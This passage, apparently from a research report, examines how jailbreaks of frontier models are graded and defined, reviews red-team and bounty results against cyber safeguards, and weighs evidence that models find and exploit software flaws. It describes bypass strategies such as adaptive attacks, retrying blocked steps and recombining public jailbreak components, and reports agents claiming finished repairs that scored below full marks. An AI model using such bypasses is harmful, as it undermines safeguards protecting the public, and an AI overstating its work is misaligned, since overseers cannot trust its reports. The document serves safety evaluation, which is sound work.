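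Anthropic's definition does not specify which models count as widely available or how often they must succeed for a flaw to be easy to find. Its classifiers also have to decide at once, before anyone can try the same code on other models, so they can only estimate from the conversation how hard the flaw is to find. This is probably one reason Anthropic blocks so many low-risk requests.

### Whether the answer gives real help

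Testers can grade a jailbroken model's answers by having experts or another AI model judge them, or by running any code they contain.

Experts can notice when an answer is vague, or detailed but wrong. They are the most trusted graders, but they are slow and expensive. Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *JADES* that a jailbreak has succeeded only if the answer accomplishes the attacker's task. They labelled 400 answers by hand as failed, partly successful or successful, and built an automated grader that splits each harmful question into up to five parts and scores each part separately. When they used it to regrade five published attacks on older models, the success rate of one attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 93% to 69%. For each attack, at most a quarter of the remaining successes were complete answers.

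Plausible errors are particularly hard to catch. An answer might list the right materials for an explosive but give the wrong proportions, and a grader without the relevant knowledge would count it as a success. Chu and colleagues added a step that checks individual facts, and tested it on 200 answers to questions with reference answers from Wikipedia. The grader's accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points, to 97%. Checking facts this way is harder for a newly discovered software flaw, because there is no reference answer.

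Most large studies use an AI model to judge answers, because people can't read tens of thousands of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well this works. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from a standard test set to four openly available models, either plainly or with one of four attacks. One automated judge picked out the answers it classified as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these on a five-point scale from outright refusal to full compliance, and the researchers compared the ratings with the verdicts of four other automated judges.

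On average, the four judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. One judge's accuracy was as low as 45% for one model's answers to plain requests, on a sample balanced so that guessing would score 50%. The judges sometimes made the same mistake, so agreement between them was not a reliable sign that they were right.

These errors favour attacks that make many attempts. One attack in the study generates up to 10,000 answers per request, and researchers usually count a success if the judge flags any of them. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand would almost certainly flag at least one in 10,000, even if the model had refused every time. In one comparison, this attack appeared the most successful but came last once the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms.

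The "coin flip" result probably exaggerates how inaccurate the automated judges are in ordinary use. The human raters scored only answers that another judge had already flagged, so the sample left out most of the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. This sampling also means the study cannot measure how many harmful answers automated judges miss. The human raters assessed whether the model complied, not whether its answer was correct, so malicious code that could never run still counted as harmful. The true rate of useful help may therefore be lower than even the corrected figures.

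Automated graders can also miss breaches. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026), one person reread 618 answers and found 494 breaches, while the automated graders had found 402. For most of the 618 answers, the main grader's output had been contradictory or lacked a verdict, so the gap would probably be smaller in a typical sample. The gap is still a reason not to assume that every published success rate is too high.

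For code, a more direct test is to run it. Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, gave AI coding agents 182 requests for malicious programs, with no existing code to work from. They tested seven models, all now old, and graded the results in stages:

| Stage | Share of all requests |
|---|---|
| The agent complied | 61% |
| An AI judge rated the result harmful | 58% |
| The code had no syntax errors | 52% |
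| The code ran to the end without an error | 27% |

A study that counted compliance as success would have reported more than twice as many successes as one that required working code. The researchers checked 100 results from across their tests by hand and disagreed with the AI judge on only three. Their judge was a more capable model than those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, and malicious code may also be easier to recognise than harmful prose.

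Code from jailbroken models may be more likely to work now than it was then. Just under half of the programs that Saha and colleagues' judge rated harmful ran without errors, whereas *CodeMimicry* (2026) reports that 97.1% of the code from its successful attacks did. The studies used different requests, so the difference doesn't measure progress precisely, but it is no longer safe to assume that a jailbroken model's code will probably fail.

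Code that runs without an error may still do nothing harmful, so the tester has to check its effect on the target. The checking software can be fooled, for example by a program that only prints a success message. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) tested its checker on four genuine exploits and 104 fakes and faults. The checker accepted the genuine exploits in all 12 runs and rejected the fakes and faults in all 312. Checking effects also works for AI agents that act on a computer. *LITMUS* (2026) compared automated verdicts with human ones in 351 cases and found that checking the machine's state matched the human verdicts slightly better than reading the agent's messages did.

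Pliny's screenshots do not appear to have been independently graded. Anthropic's finding that they contained only public information is plausible, but it is the company's own. Anthropic also said that a wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a technique that evades the classifiers might also evade a review that looks for similar warning signs.

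The two sides also used the word "jailbreak" differently. Anthropic's spokesperson said a true jailbreak has to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. Three weeks later, the company was using the word for minor bypasses that give no such help, and the severity scale it proposed in July has a level for jailbreaks that add nothing to an attacker's abilities. By that later usage, Pliny probably did jailbreak Fable 5 by getting past some of its refusals. Nothing Pliny is known to have published shows that the cyber classifiers failed or that Fable 5 gave dangerous help.

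Other sources treated the bypass as established. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) stated that somebody had bypassed the restriction on creating cyberattacks. 0DIN, which tests models against a catalogue of known attacks, named Pliny's post as the immediate cause of the export controls, but Anthropic attributes them to Amazon's report.

0DIN also counted 11 working jailbreaks of Fable 5 before the shutdown cut its tests short, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8. But an outside tester whom Anthropic cited at launch had tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on Fable 5 without getting a harmful answer to any single cyber request. Both results could be right. 0DIN's jailbreaks may have been about subjects other than cyber or taken several turns, or 0DIN may have counted answers as successes that the other tester would have graded as harmless.

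## Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A count of jailbreaks, such as the 11 that 0DIN reported for Fable 5, doesn't show how much each one unblocks. That is why so much of the argument over Fable 5 was about whether any jailbreak was "universal". Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of the model and that Amazon's was narrow. But organisations define "universal" differently, so a technique that is universal by one definition can be narrow by another.

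### Definitions in use

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as a method that bypasses a model's safeguards very broadly, "unblocking a wide range of cyber capabilities". Three days earlier, in the Fable 5 system card, it had used a stricter definition, under which a universal jailbreak unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once, while a task-specific one lets the model complete a particular task. Both definitions cover only cyber, so a technique could meet them without unblocking anything in chemistry or biology.

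CNAS instead calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text gets prohibited answers to many different requests, potentially in unrelated domains. Its example is a prompt from the early days of ChatGPT that worked on forbidden questions about hacking, weapons and sex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has a similar definition, in which the jailbreak must work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one.

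FAR.AI's head, Gleave, describes universal jailbreaks as ones that work consistently across a wide variety of harmful queries. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* requires a universal jailbreak to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

Suppose a tester has a strategy that succeeds on nearly every cyber task but takes an hour of rewriting each time. It is universal by Anthropic's definition because it unblocks a wide range of capabilities, but not by CNAS's or OpenAI's, because the text changes with every request. Suppose another tester has a fixed paragraph that gets answers to 80% of single questions about hacking but fails whenever the model has to carry out an attack over many steps. FAR.AI would call that paragraph universal, but it does not meet the definition in Anthropic's system card because most of the tasks remain blocked.

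In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the classifiers that Anthropic, their employer, uses to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked outside testers to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They defined a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a domain. They reported that nobody had found one, but by this they meant that no attack had answered all eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One attack answered more than five of the eight, which is a majority, so it appears universal by the paper's own definition. FAR.AI would count it as universal if it answered seven questions but not if it answered six, and the researchers did not report which it was.

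| Source | What has to stay the same | What it has to unblock | How much of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 12 statement | The method | Cyber capabilities | "A wide range" |
| Anthropic, system card | The jailbreak | Cyber tasks | Most or all |
| CNAS | The added text | Requests, possibly in unrelated domains | Many |
| OpenAI | The design of the attack | Prohibited requests | Many |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | The attack | Harmful requests in one domain | More than three quarters |
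| Cunningham and colleagues | The strategy | Eight questions about weapons | A majority by definition, all eight in the main result |

### Anthropic's three grades

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic sorted jailbreaks into three grades. Minor jailbreaks, such as the engineer's reworded request about malware, don't unblock anything clearly harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific, clearly harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic considers most narrow harmful jailbreaks low to moderate in severity, because their narrowness limits what an attacker can do. It expects people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, and said on June 12 that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually.

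The grades combine the range of behaviour that a jailbreak unblocks with how dangerous that behaviour is. A technique that unblocked every request in the safety margin but nothing more dangerous would be very broad, yet Anthropic would presumably grade it as minor. So Anthropic made two separate claims when it called Amazon's technique narrow on June 12 and minor on June 30. Testing the technique on many other tasks would show whether it was narrow, but showing that it was minor would require judging how dangerous its output was.

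### Measuring breadth

To measure how broadly a jailbreak works, a tester writes the technique down, stops changing it, and applies it to held-out tasks, meaning tasks its inventor did not use while developing it. Otherwise the results may be misleading, because an inventor can tune a technique to the examples at hand, even unintentionally. The tasks should come from several categories of attack, and the tester should run each task several times and report the success rate for each category.

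The tester also needs to know that the model could do the tasks if nothing blocked it. For its tests of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic chose tasks that the older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete. If Fable 5 failed, the likely cause was a refusal or a block rather than a lack of skill.

In an invented example, a tester uses 40 tasks, five in each of eight categories. The tester runs each task five times and counts the task as a success if the technique works in at least three runs.

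| Category | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Writing exploits | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Breaking into networks | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Gaining extra privileges | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Writing malware | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Hiding from security software | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Stealing data | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Attacking industrial systems | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| **Total** | **3 of 40 (7.5%)** | **34 of 40 (85%)** |

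Technique A is narrow by any of the definitions. Its overall success rate of 7.5% is misleading because it works on most of the tasks in one category and on none elsewhere. Technique B works in every category and passes FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters, but 40 tasks is a small sample. If they are typical of a much larger set, the 95% confidence interval for B's success rate is about 71% to 93%, so B might fall below the threshold in a bigger test. The results for single categories are even less certain. Technique A failed on all five malware tasks, but a technique that worked on 45% of such tasks would fail on five in a row about one time in 20.

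The reported success rate also depends on how successes are counted. If one success in five runs were enough to count a task as a success, a technique that worked only 20% of the time on every task would succeed on about two thirds of them. Reporting only "67% of tasks" would make the technique look much more reliable than it is.

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks that require a model to reproduce known flaws in open-source software. With the safeguards' blocking switched off, the model succeeded on 83.0% of tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly affected the model's ability. With blocking on, the jailbroken model succeeded on 10.0%, which fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

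The zero result shows that OpenAI fixed this particular attack, but it is weak evidence about variations on it. CyberGym has only one kind of task, so the test covered many programs but not different kinds of attack. OpenAI called the technique universal, presumably because it worked on shorter requests, but it failed on 90% of these tasks even before the fix.

### Single replies, conversations and long tasks

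CNAS treats a jailbreak's depth separately from its breadth. A jailbreak may work for a single reply, a conversation of several turns, or a long task in which the model acts as an agent, running commands and responding to the results. A broad but shallow jailbreak can get the model to answer questions about every kind of attack without enabling it to carry out any of them.

A cyberattack takes many steps, so it matters a great deal whether a single jailbreak keeps working across them. OpenAI says that meaningful help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and the attacker's effort rises exponentially. OpenAI therefore worries less about jailbreaks that are specific to one task.

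The arithmetic supports OpenAI's position if a single block ends the attempt. A technique that gets past the safeguards 95% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, would get through 100 steps without a block only 0.6% of the time. But if the attacker can retry a blocked step, the whole attack takes only about 105 tries. The number of tries then grows in proportion to the number of steps, which is much less reassuring. Retrying does leave a record of blocked requests, and OpenAI says it can restrict or ban accounts with such a record.

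Anthropic's automated attacker could retry in this way. According to the Anthropic system card, it was an AI agent that could take up to 400 turns, break a task into smaller pieces and go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. Anthropic doesn't think the 5% is a serious weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that the new safeguards were much harder to get past by retrying, at least for this attacker.

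Long tasks also give classifiers more to analyze. The security firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware out of a model with safeguards like Fable 5's and failed. It found that the classifiers responded not only to suspicious words but also to the overall pattern of the work once enough pieces had appeared. But a block can come late. In a test of exploit writing with no jailbreak, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Whether an attacker could get something useful before being flagged depends on the task.

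### What "no universal jailbreak found" supports

If testers report finding no universal jailbreak, the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly they searched. Anthropic has published details of several such searches.

| Safeguards tested | Testers | Effort | Universal jailbreaks | Lesser successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons classifiers on Sonnet 4.5 | Bounty hunters | 1,736 hours, about 198,000 attempts | None | One answered more than five of eight questions |
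| Cyber safeguards like Fable 5's, on Opus 4.8 | Bounty hunters (public contest) | About 1,000 hours, about 100,000 attempts | None | Two, each for a single task |
| Cyber safeguards on Fable 5 itself | Bounty hunters (private contest) | 2,000 submissions | None | None |
| Mostly cyber safeguards like Fable 5's, on Opus 4.8 | Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Two efforts of about five days each | None | A Firefox exploit, some simpler tasks and some single replies |

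The best-known of these results comes from Cunningham and colleagues in January 2026. They offered rewards of up to $35,000, gave testers sample questions to practise on, and estimated the hours from usage logs. The search was serious, but its questions were about weapons of mass destruction, so it is not direct evidence about cyber safeguards.

Most of the evidence for Fable 5 comes from Opus 4.8 with similar but not identical safeguards. Anthropic also acknowledges that the contestants could not automate their attacks heavily, because they had no API access, or rewind a conversation after a block, although real attackers can often do both.

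#### The 3/n rule

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

With 198,000 failures, this gives a success rate of at most about 1 in 66,000. With the 2,000 submissions on Fable 5 itself, the upper limit is about 1 in 670. Even at 1 in 66,000, someone who needs only one success could expect about 15 from a million automated attempts.

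The larger problem is that the attempts are not independent. The January testers averaged over 100 attempts an hour, so most attempts must have been small changes to earlier ones. It may make more sense to count whole campaigns instead. One tester needed 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak against an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers. If that is a typical campaign, the January testers' 1,736 hours amount to about 17 campaigns, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 66,000 per attempt to about 16% per campaign. This estimate is crude, but it is probably closer to what a developer wants to know, which is whether the next determined team will succeed.

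Attackers also learn, so *p* does not stay the same. They find out what triggers the safeguards, share what works and invent new techniques. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), a team at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran four families of automated attacks on the two models, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The team reported that both models resisted most attacks, that the successes came mainly from attacks that adapted to the model's replies, and that fixed disguises almost never worked. A million failures with fixed disguises would therefore be weak evidence about whether an attacker who adapts would succeed.

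Cunningham and colleagues report that bounty hunters sent about 569,000 queries to an intermediate version of the classifiers without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. Applying the 3/*n* rule to that result would have put the success rate below 1 in 190,000. But expert testers outside the bounty programme then found universal jailbreaks of the same system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

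In the same paper, the intermediate version had five serious failures in 569,000 queries, and the final version had one in 198,000. At the intermediate version's rate, the final version would have had between one and two, so finding only one is weak evidence that it was safer. The researchers had better evidence of improvement over their oldest system, which had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, four of them universal. They also found that ordinary software bugs around the classifiers could act as jailbreaks, which tests of the classifiers alone might miss.

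So "no universal jailbreak found" is evidence of how much effort such a jailbreak would take, because people with these skills, tools and rewards did not succeed in this much time. It does not show that no such jailbreak exists, and Anthropic does not claim that it does. The company says in the system card that it expects Fable 5's classifiers to hold up for "several days of continuous attack" by top experts.

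### The UK institute's results

AISI has had more publicly reported success than any other tester. In April 2026 it found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS.

AISI did at least as well against the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, often within hours. Some worked on long agent tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without weakening the model's abilities. These jailbreaks were therefore broad and deep. OpenAI worked to fix each one before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

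AISI had advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks. It could read OpenAI's exact policy wording and the misuse-monitoring model's reasoning, and it saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each request. "Within hours" is therefore probably too short an estimate for a criminal starting from nothing. The weaknesses are still real, though, and someone without this access might find them more slowly.

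The results for Fable 5, which AISI's Xander Davies had summarised on launch day, were less complete. AISI could get the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws, and sometimes to carry out several malicious steps in a row. But according to Anthropic's system card, AISI could not yet get it to complete long tasks reliably. AISI was still testing, and working on changes to the attack that might achieve this, when Anthropic released the model.

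AISI's progress is compatible with Anthropic's statement three days later, on June 12, that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, if "universal" means unblocking most cyber tasks from start to finish. By FAR.AI's definition, which counts answers to requests, AISI may already have had one. Readers can't tell from the system card, because AISI gave neither a success rate nor a list of the questions it tried. The June 12 statement did not mention that a government team had made this much progress in a few days, though Anthropic had published that in a much longer document.

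AISI's results are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's June 30 statement that it considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far to be minor. AISI had got the model to answer questions about exploiting flaws and to take malicious actions, and Anthropic itself lists exploit development as a high-risk cyber use. Anthropic did not explain its assessment. It may have judged the answers too basic to matter, or it may have been considering only reports made after launch.

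AISI warned that the time it took to attack Fable 5's safeguards was not a measure of how the model compared with others, because it had tested Fable 5 in a compressed period and had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. AISI broke an OpenAI model in six hours and had not fully broken Fable 5 after more than two days, but this difference does not establish that Fable 5 was safer. As of late October 2026, AISI had not announced a final result for Fable 5's safeguards on its blog.

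### FAR.AI's leaderboard

A fairer comparison uses the same attacks on every model, as FAR.AI did with four models in July 2026. FAR.AI split known jailbreaks into components, built a toolkit that recombined them automatically, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. It then estimated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each model.

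| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyber alone, $58 for an attack that worked in every domain |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is so large that it probably reflects a real difference in safeguards. Some of the successful attacks used components from public forums and code repositories, which FAR.AI says anyone could find in about fifteen minutes.

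The figures for the two strongest models are estimates of the least an attacker would need to spend with this toolkit, and FAR.AI deliberately left some attacks out. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that the headline costs assume a low-effort attacker, and that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks for some models by about ten. The costs also exclude the work of building the toolkit. Even $14,000 is not much money for a criminal group or a government, and it is less than half of the top reward in Anthropic's bounty programme.

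The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much jailbreak findings can depend on the tester. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, while AISI had found one in every round of its earlier testing. OpenAI's fixes between the two evaluations may explain some of the difference, but AISI also had inside information and could change its approach as it went. The leaderboard alone would have made the model look much harder to break than AISI found it to be.

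### Models released since

The published evidence on newer models is mostly from their developers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI says that Astra also resists jailbreaks better over longer tasks. The refusal rates suggest real progress, but they cover only the model's own refusals, which are one layer of its protection. It is also unclear from these rates whether the remaining 8.5% were scattered failures or came from one technique that succeeds nearly every time.

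The Italian researchers added Fable 5.1 to a later version of their study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). They also tightened their grading, counting an attack as a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. Fable 5.1 resisted most of the attacks too, but the test again used automated tools rather than experts who had days to work on one model.

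### When a narrow jailbreak matters more

Universal jailbreaks are generally more dangerous, because an attacker who has one does not need a new technique for every step. But a narrow jailbreak can be worse if the one thing it unblocks is dangerous enough. For example, it might get a model to find a serious, unknown flaw in software that millions of people use. The attacker could keep using the flaw after the model's developer had blocked the jailbreak, even if the jailbreak worked only once. The severity scale Anthropic proposed in July therefore lets reviewers raise the rating of a narrow or unreliable technique because of a single output.

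Task-specific jailbreaks may matter more than OpenAI suggests. One of the three disasters that OpenAI designs its cyber safeguards to prevent is the discovery of a flaw in widely used software that would let malicious code spread between machines by itself. Finding such a flaw may take hundreds of turns, but they all belong to the same task, so a deep and narrow jailbreak could be enough. A narrow technique can also do a lot of damage if an attacker repeats it, for instance by searching thousands of programs for one type of flaw.

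A broad jailbreak may give an attacker very little. The model may be too weak to help with a serious attack, or the technique may need a lot of skill and so many retries that the developer notices and bans the account. The attack on Grok 4.5 was broad and cost only $24, but its value to an attacker depends on what Grok can do.

The Firefox exploit that Trajectory Labs obtained is the clearest published example of a narrow jailbreak with a serious result. The company used a single strategy and took five days to adapt it to the safeguards Anthropic launched with Fable 5. Its other jailbreaks worked only on individual, simpler tasks. The Firefox exploit posed limited danger because the next version of the browser had already fixed the flaws used in the test, and the test left out some of the browser's usual defences.

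## Showing that a model found or exploited a vulnerability

A model may be good at finding flaws whether or not anyone can jailbreak it. The best-known claims that a model found vulnerabilities concern Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it said the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities within a few weeks, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an extension to about 150 more.

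By November, the maintainers of open-source programs had fixed 629 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A claim that thousands were found can also be accurate, because finding a flaw and having it fixed are different stages of proof.

### The ladder of proof

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible description | The model has a hypothesis | Whether the flaw exists |
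| A reproducible crash or broken security rule | The program misbehaves on a particular input | Whether an attacker could reach the flaw or gain anything from it |
| The maintainer's confirmation | Someone who knows the code accepts that it is a vulnerability | Whether it is new, and how much harm it could do |
| A CVE number or a patch | Someone recorded the flaw or changed the code | Whether the fix works and users have installed it |
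| A proof of concept | Somebody can trigger the flaw on demand | Whether triggering it gives an attacker control or data |
| An exploit that works on a realistic, defended target | An attacker could use the flaw | Whether anyone has, and whether it works on other set-ups |

Researchers don't always follow these steps in order. They often send a proof of concept with their first report, before the maintainer has confirmed the vulnerability.

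Memory errors are the easiest flaws to prove, because a tool such as AddressSanitizer stops the program as soon as it accesses memory it should not. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account of the model, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say that they had earlier used Opus 4.6 to find and report 112 Firefox bugs, all of which turned out to be real. Logic flaws are harder to prove. A login page that lets in the wrong person does not crash, so somebody has to decide what the page was supposed to do. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check logic flaws nearly as reliably as memory errors.

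Most crashes also aren't very useful to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects, and graded the worst crash from each run on five tiers, from a basic crash to full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each got past the second tier only once. Mythos Preview did much better, with 595 crashes on the lowest two tiers, a handful on the next two, and full control of ten fully patched programs. Still, only about one in sixty of its crashes gave full control.

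Mythos Preview could crash the video software FFmpeg using a flaw that had gone undetected through 16 years of testing, but Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. By contrast, the model wrote a working exploit for a 17-year-old flaw it found in the operating system FreeBSD, which gave a stranger on the internet complete control of a server. From the code alone, the researchers might have expected a standard defence to block the attack, but writing the exploit showed that FreeBSD had not applied that defence to this code.

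Modern systems have several layers of defence, so one flaw is often not enough to complete an attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between turning a flaw into an exploit primitive, such as the ability to write to memory, and combining several primitives into a complete attack. On Linux, Mythos Preview chained two to four flaws in nearly a dozen cases to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. It also found flaws that could be triggered remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to break into Linux from another computer.

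The choice of target can make a result look stronger than it is. Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, while Opus 4.6 wrote two in several hundred attempts. According to a footnote, the target imitated one part of Firefox, without the sandbox that normally confines an attacker who has exploited the engine. The comparison between the models is still informative, but the exploits would not have let a malicious website take over a user's computer.

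CVE numbers are an unreliable way to count flaws. At least four findings on Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) have two CVE numbers each, and maintainers have fixed other flaws without publishing any notice.

### Known, planted and new flaws

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about. An N-day is a publicly known flaw that some users have not yet patched. A model can "find" an N-day by recalling it from its training data. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs.

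A public patch can also reveal the vulnerability, because comparing the code before and after the repair shows what was wrong. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, call the patch a roadmap to the bug. Hints in the request also reveal it, as they did in the GPT-4 experiment that Siddik cites.

Tests on known flaws (N-days) are still useful, since many real attacks exploit them. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. This is good evidence that the time between a patch's publication and the first attacks could soon shrink. It provides little evidence about whether the model could have discovered the flaws.

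Testers can avoid published answers by planting flaws of their own, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. They then know how many flaws there are, so they can count the ones the model misses. But a planted flaw may be simpler than a natural one or look out of place in the surrounding code. If testers add it to a well-known program, the model may also find it by comparing the code with a memorized original.

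Only a search for zero-days tests discovery directly. Carlini and colleagues rightly argue that a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about, but it is hard to establish that nobody knew. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, found several cases in Anthropic's records where a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report. The security firm AISLE had found one flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. The model may have found such flaws independently, which would still be evidence of ability, but maintainers learned nothing new from its findings.

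New flaws also differ in how novel they are. When Mythos Preview scanned curl, a widely used program for transferring data, it used curl's list of past vulnerabilities to look for variants, according to its report. A new flaw that resembles a published one is still a real discovery, but it is probably easier to find than one that resembles no known flaw.

Anyone claiming a discovery should therefore report the version of the code, the model's training cut-off date, what the prompt revealed about the flaw, and whether the model had internet access. They should also report who searched for earlier reports and patches, and when. Anthropic ran its searches for new flaws without internet access, so the model could not look up the answer, but it could still have recalled it from its training data.

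### A study of nonpublic vulnerabilities

Another approach is to test models on real, unpublished flaws. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) did this in October with five software environments, described in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* Four contained flaws that the researchers had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately that were still unpatched. They built the fifth by modifying a protocol.

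Seven systems, each a model in a harness, had up to three hours to write an exploit or repair the flaw. Sometimes the instructions also included where in the code to look. Fixed tests, not an AI judge, scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A repair also had to keep the software working.

| Model | Harness | Exploit score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 0.60 | 0.22 |
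| GLM-5.3 | OpenCode | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | OpenCode | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| OpenAI's "Daybreak Blue" cyber-access service | Codex | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | OpenCode | 0.04 | 0.22 |

Because the scores include partial credit, Opus 5's 0.60 is not a 60% success rate. The scores show that some models can make real progress on exploits with no published solution to copy. Average exploit scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.60 across environments, and repair scored higher than attack in two environments and lower in three.

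The researchers also tested three systems on 209 publicly disclosed flaws, and GPT-5.5 produced a successful attack on 201 of them. Scores on nonpublic flaws were much lower, but Heldt and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to memorization, because the models, tasks and scoring all differed between the two tests. On the disclosed flaws, the systems received details of the crash and only had to reproduce it.

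Telling the systems where to look raised the repair scores in three of the five environments and made no difference in the other two. In a separate experiment with GPT-6 Sol, the same hints slightly lowered the exploit scores, but with only seven pairs of runs, the drop is probably noise.

Two of the study's findings support checking results externally. In nine of the 12 nonpublic cases where an agent said it had completed a repair and the score was known, the repair earned less than full marks. And after a defender had stopped the original exploit, another exploit still worked in 92 of 524 testing periods (18%). Some of these periods covered unfinished repairs, so 18% is not a failure rate for finished patches, but it does show that blocking one exploit is weak evidence that a flaw is gone.

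Five environments, chosen because the researchers had expertise in them, cannot represent software in general. Because the flaws are kept secret, outsiders need permission to repeat the work. The researchers note that a flaw with no public solution could still have been in a model's training data. More importantly for claims of discovery, they already knew that each environment contained a flaw. The study therefore measures how well models exploit and repair flaws, not how often they find one in a large program that may have none.

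### What the humans did

A claim that a model found a vulnerability can describe very different amounts of human help. A good record states whether the model or a person did each step: choosing the target, narrowing the search, rejecting bad results and finishing the exploit.

For Anthropic's zero-day searches, staff chose the program and gave the model a short prompt that amounted to "find a vulnerability". The model ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and separate copies each examined a different file. Another copy then filtered out trivial reports. Human experts checked the most serious findings before Anthropic sent them to maintainers. For the FreeBSD flaw, Carlini and colleagues say that no human took part in the discovery or the exploit after the first request. Another company had previously got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human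 guidance, and the two results would look the same without a record of that guidance.

Mythos Preview found the browser flaws and built the initial exploits on its own, and the researchers then worked with it to make the exploits more serious. One finished attack let a malicious web page write to the core of the operating system. This attack is strong evidence of what experts can do with the model, but weaker evidence of what the model can do alone, because the researchers helped develop it.

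Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This suggests that the user needs little skill. But these engineers worked at the company that built the model, and security experts there had already developed methods for running it, so an outsider might not have done as well.

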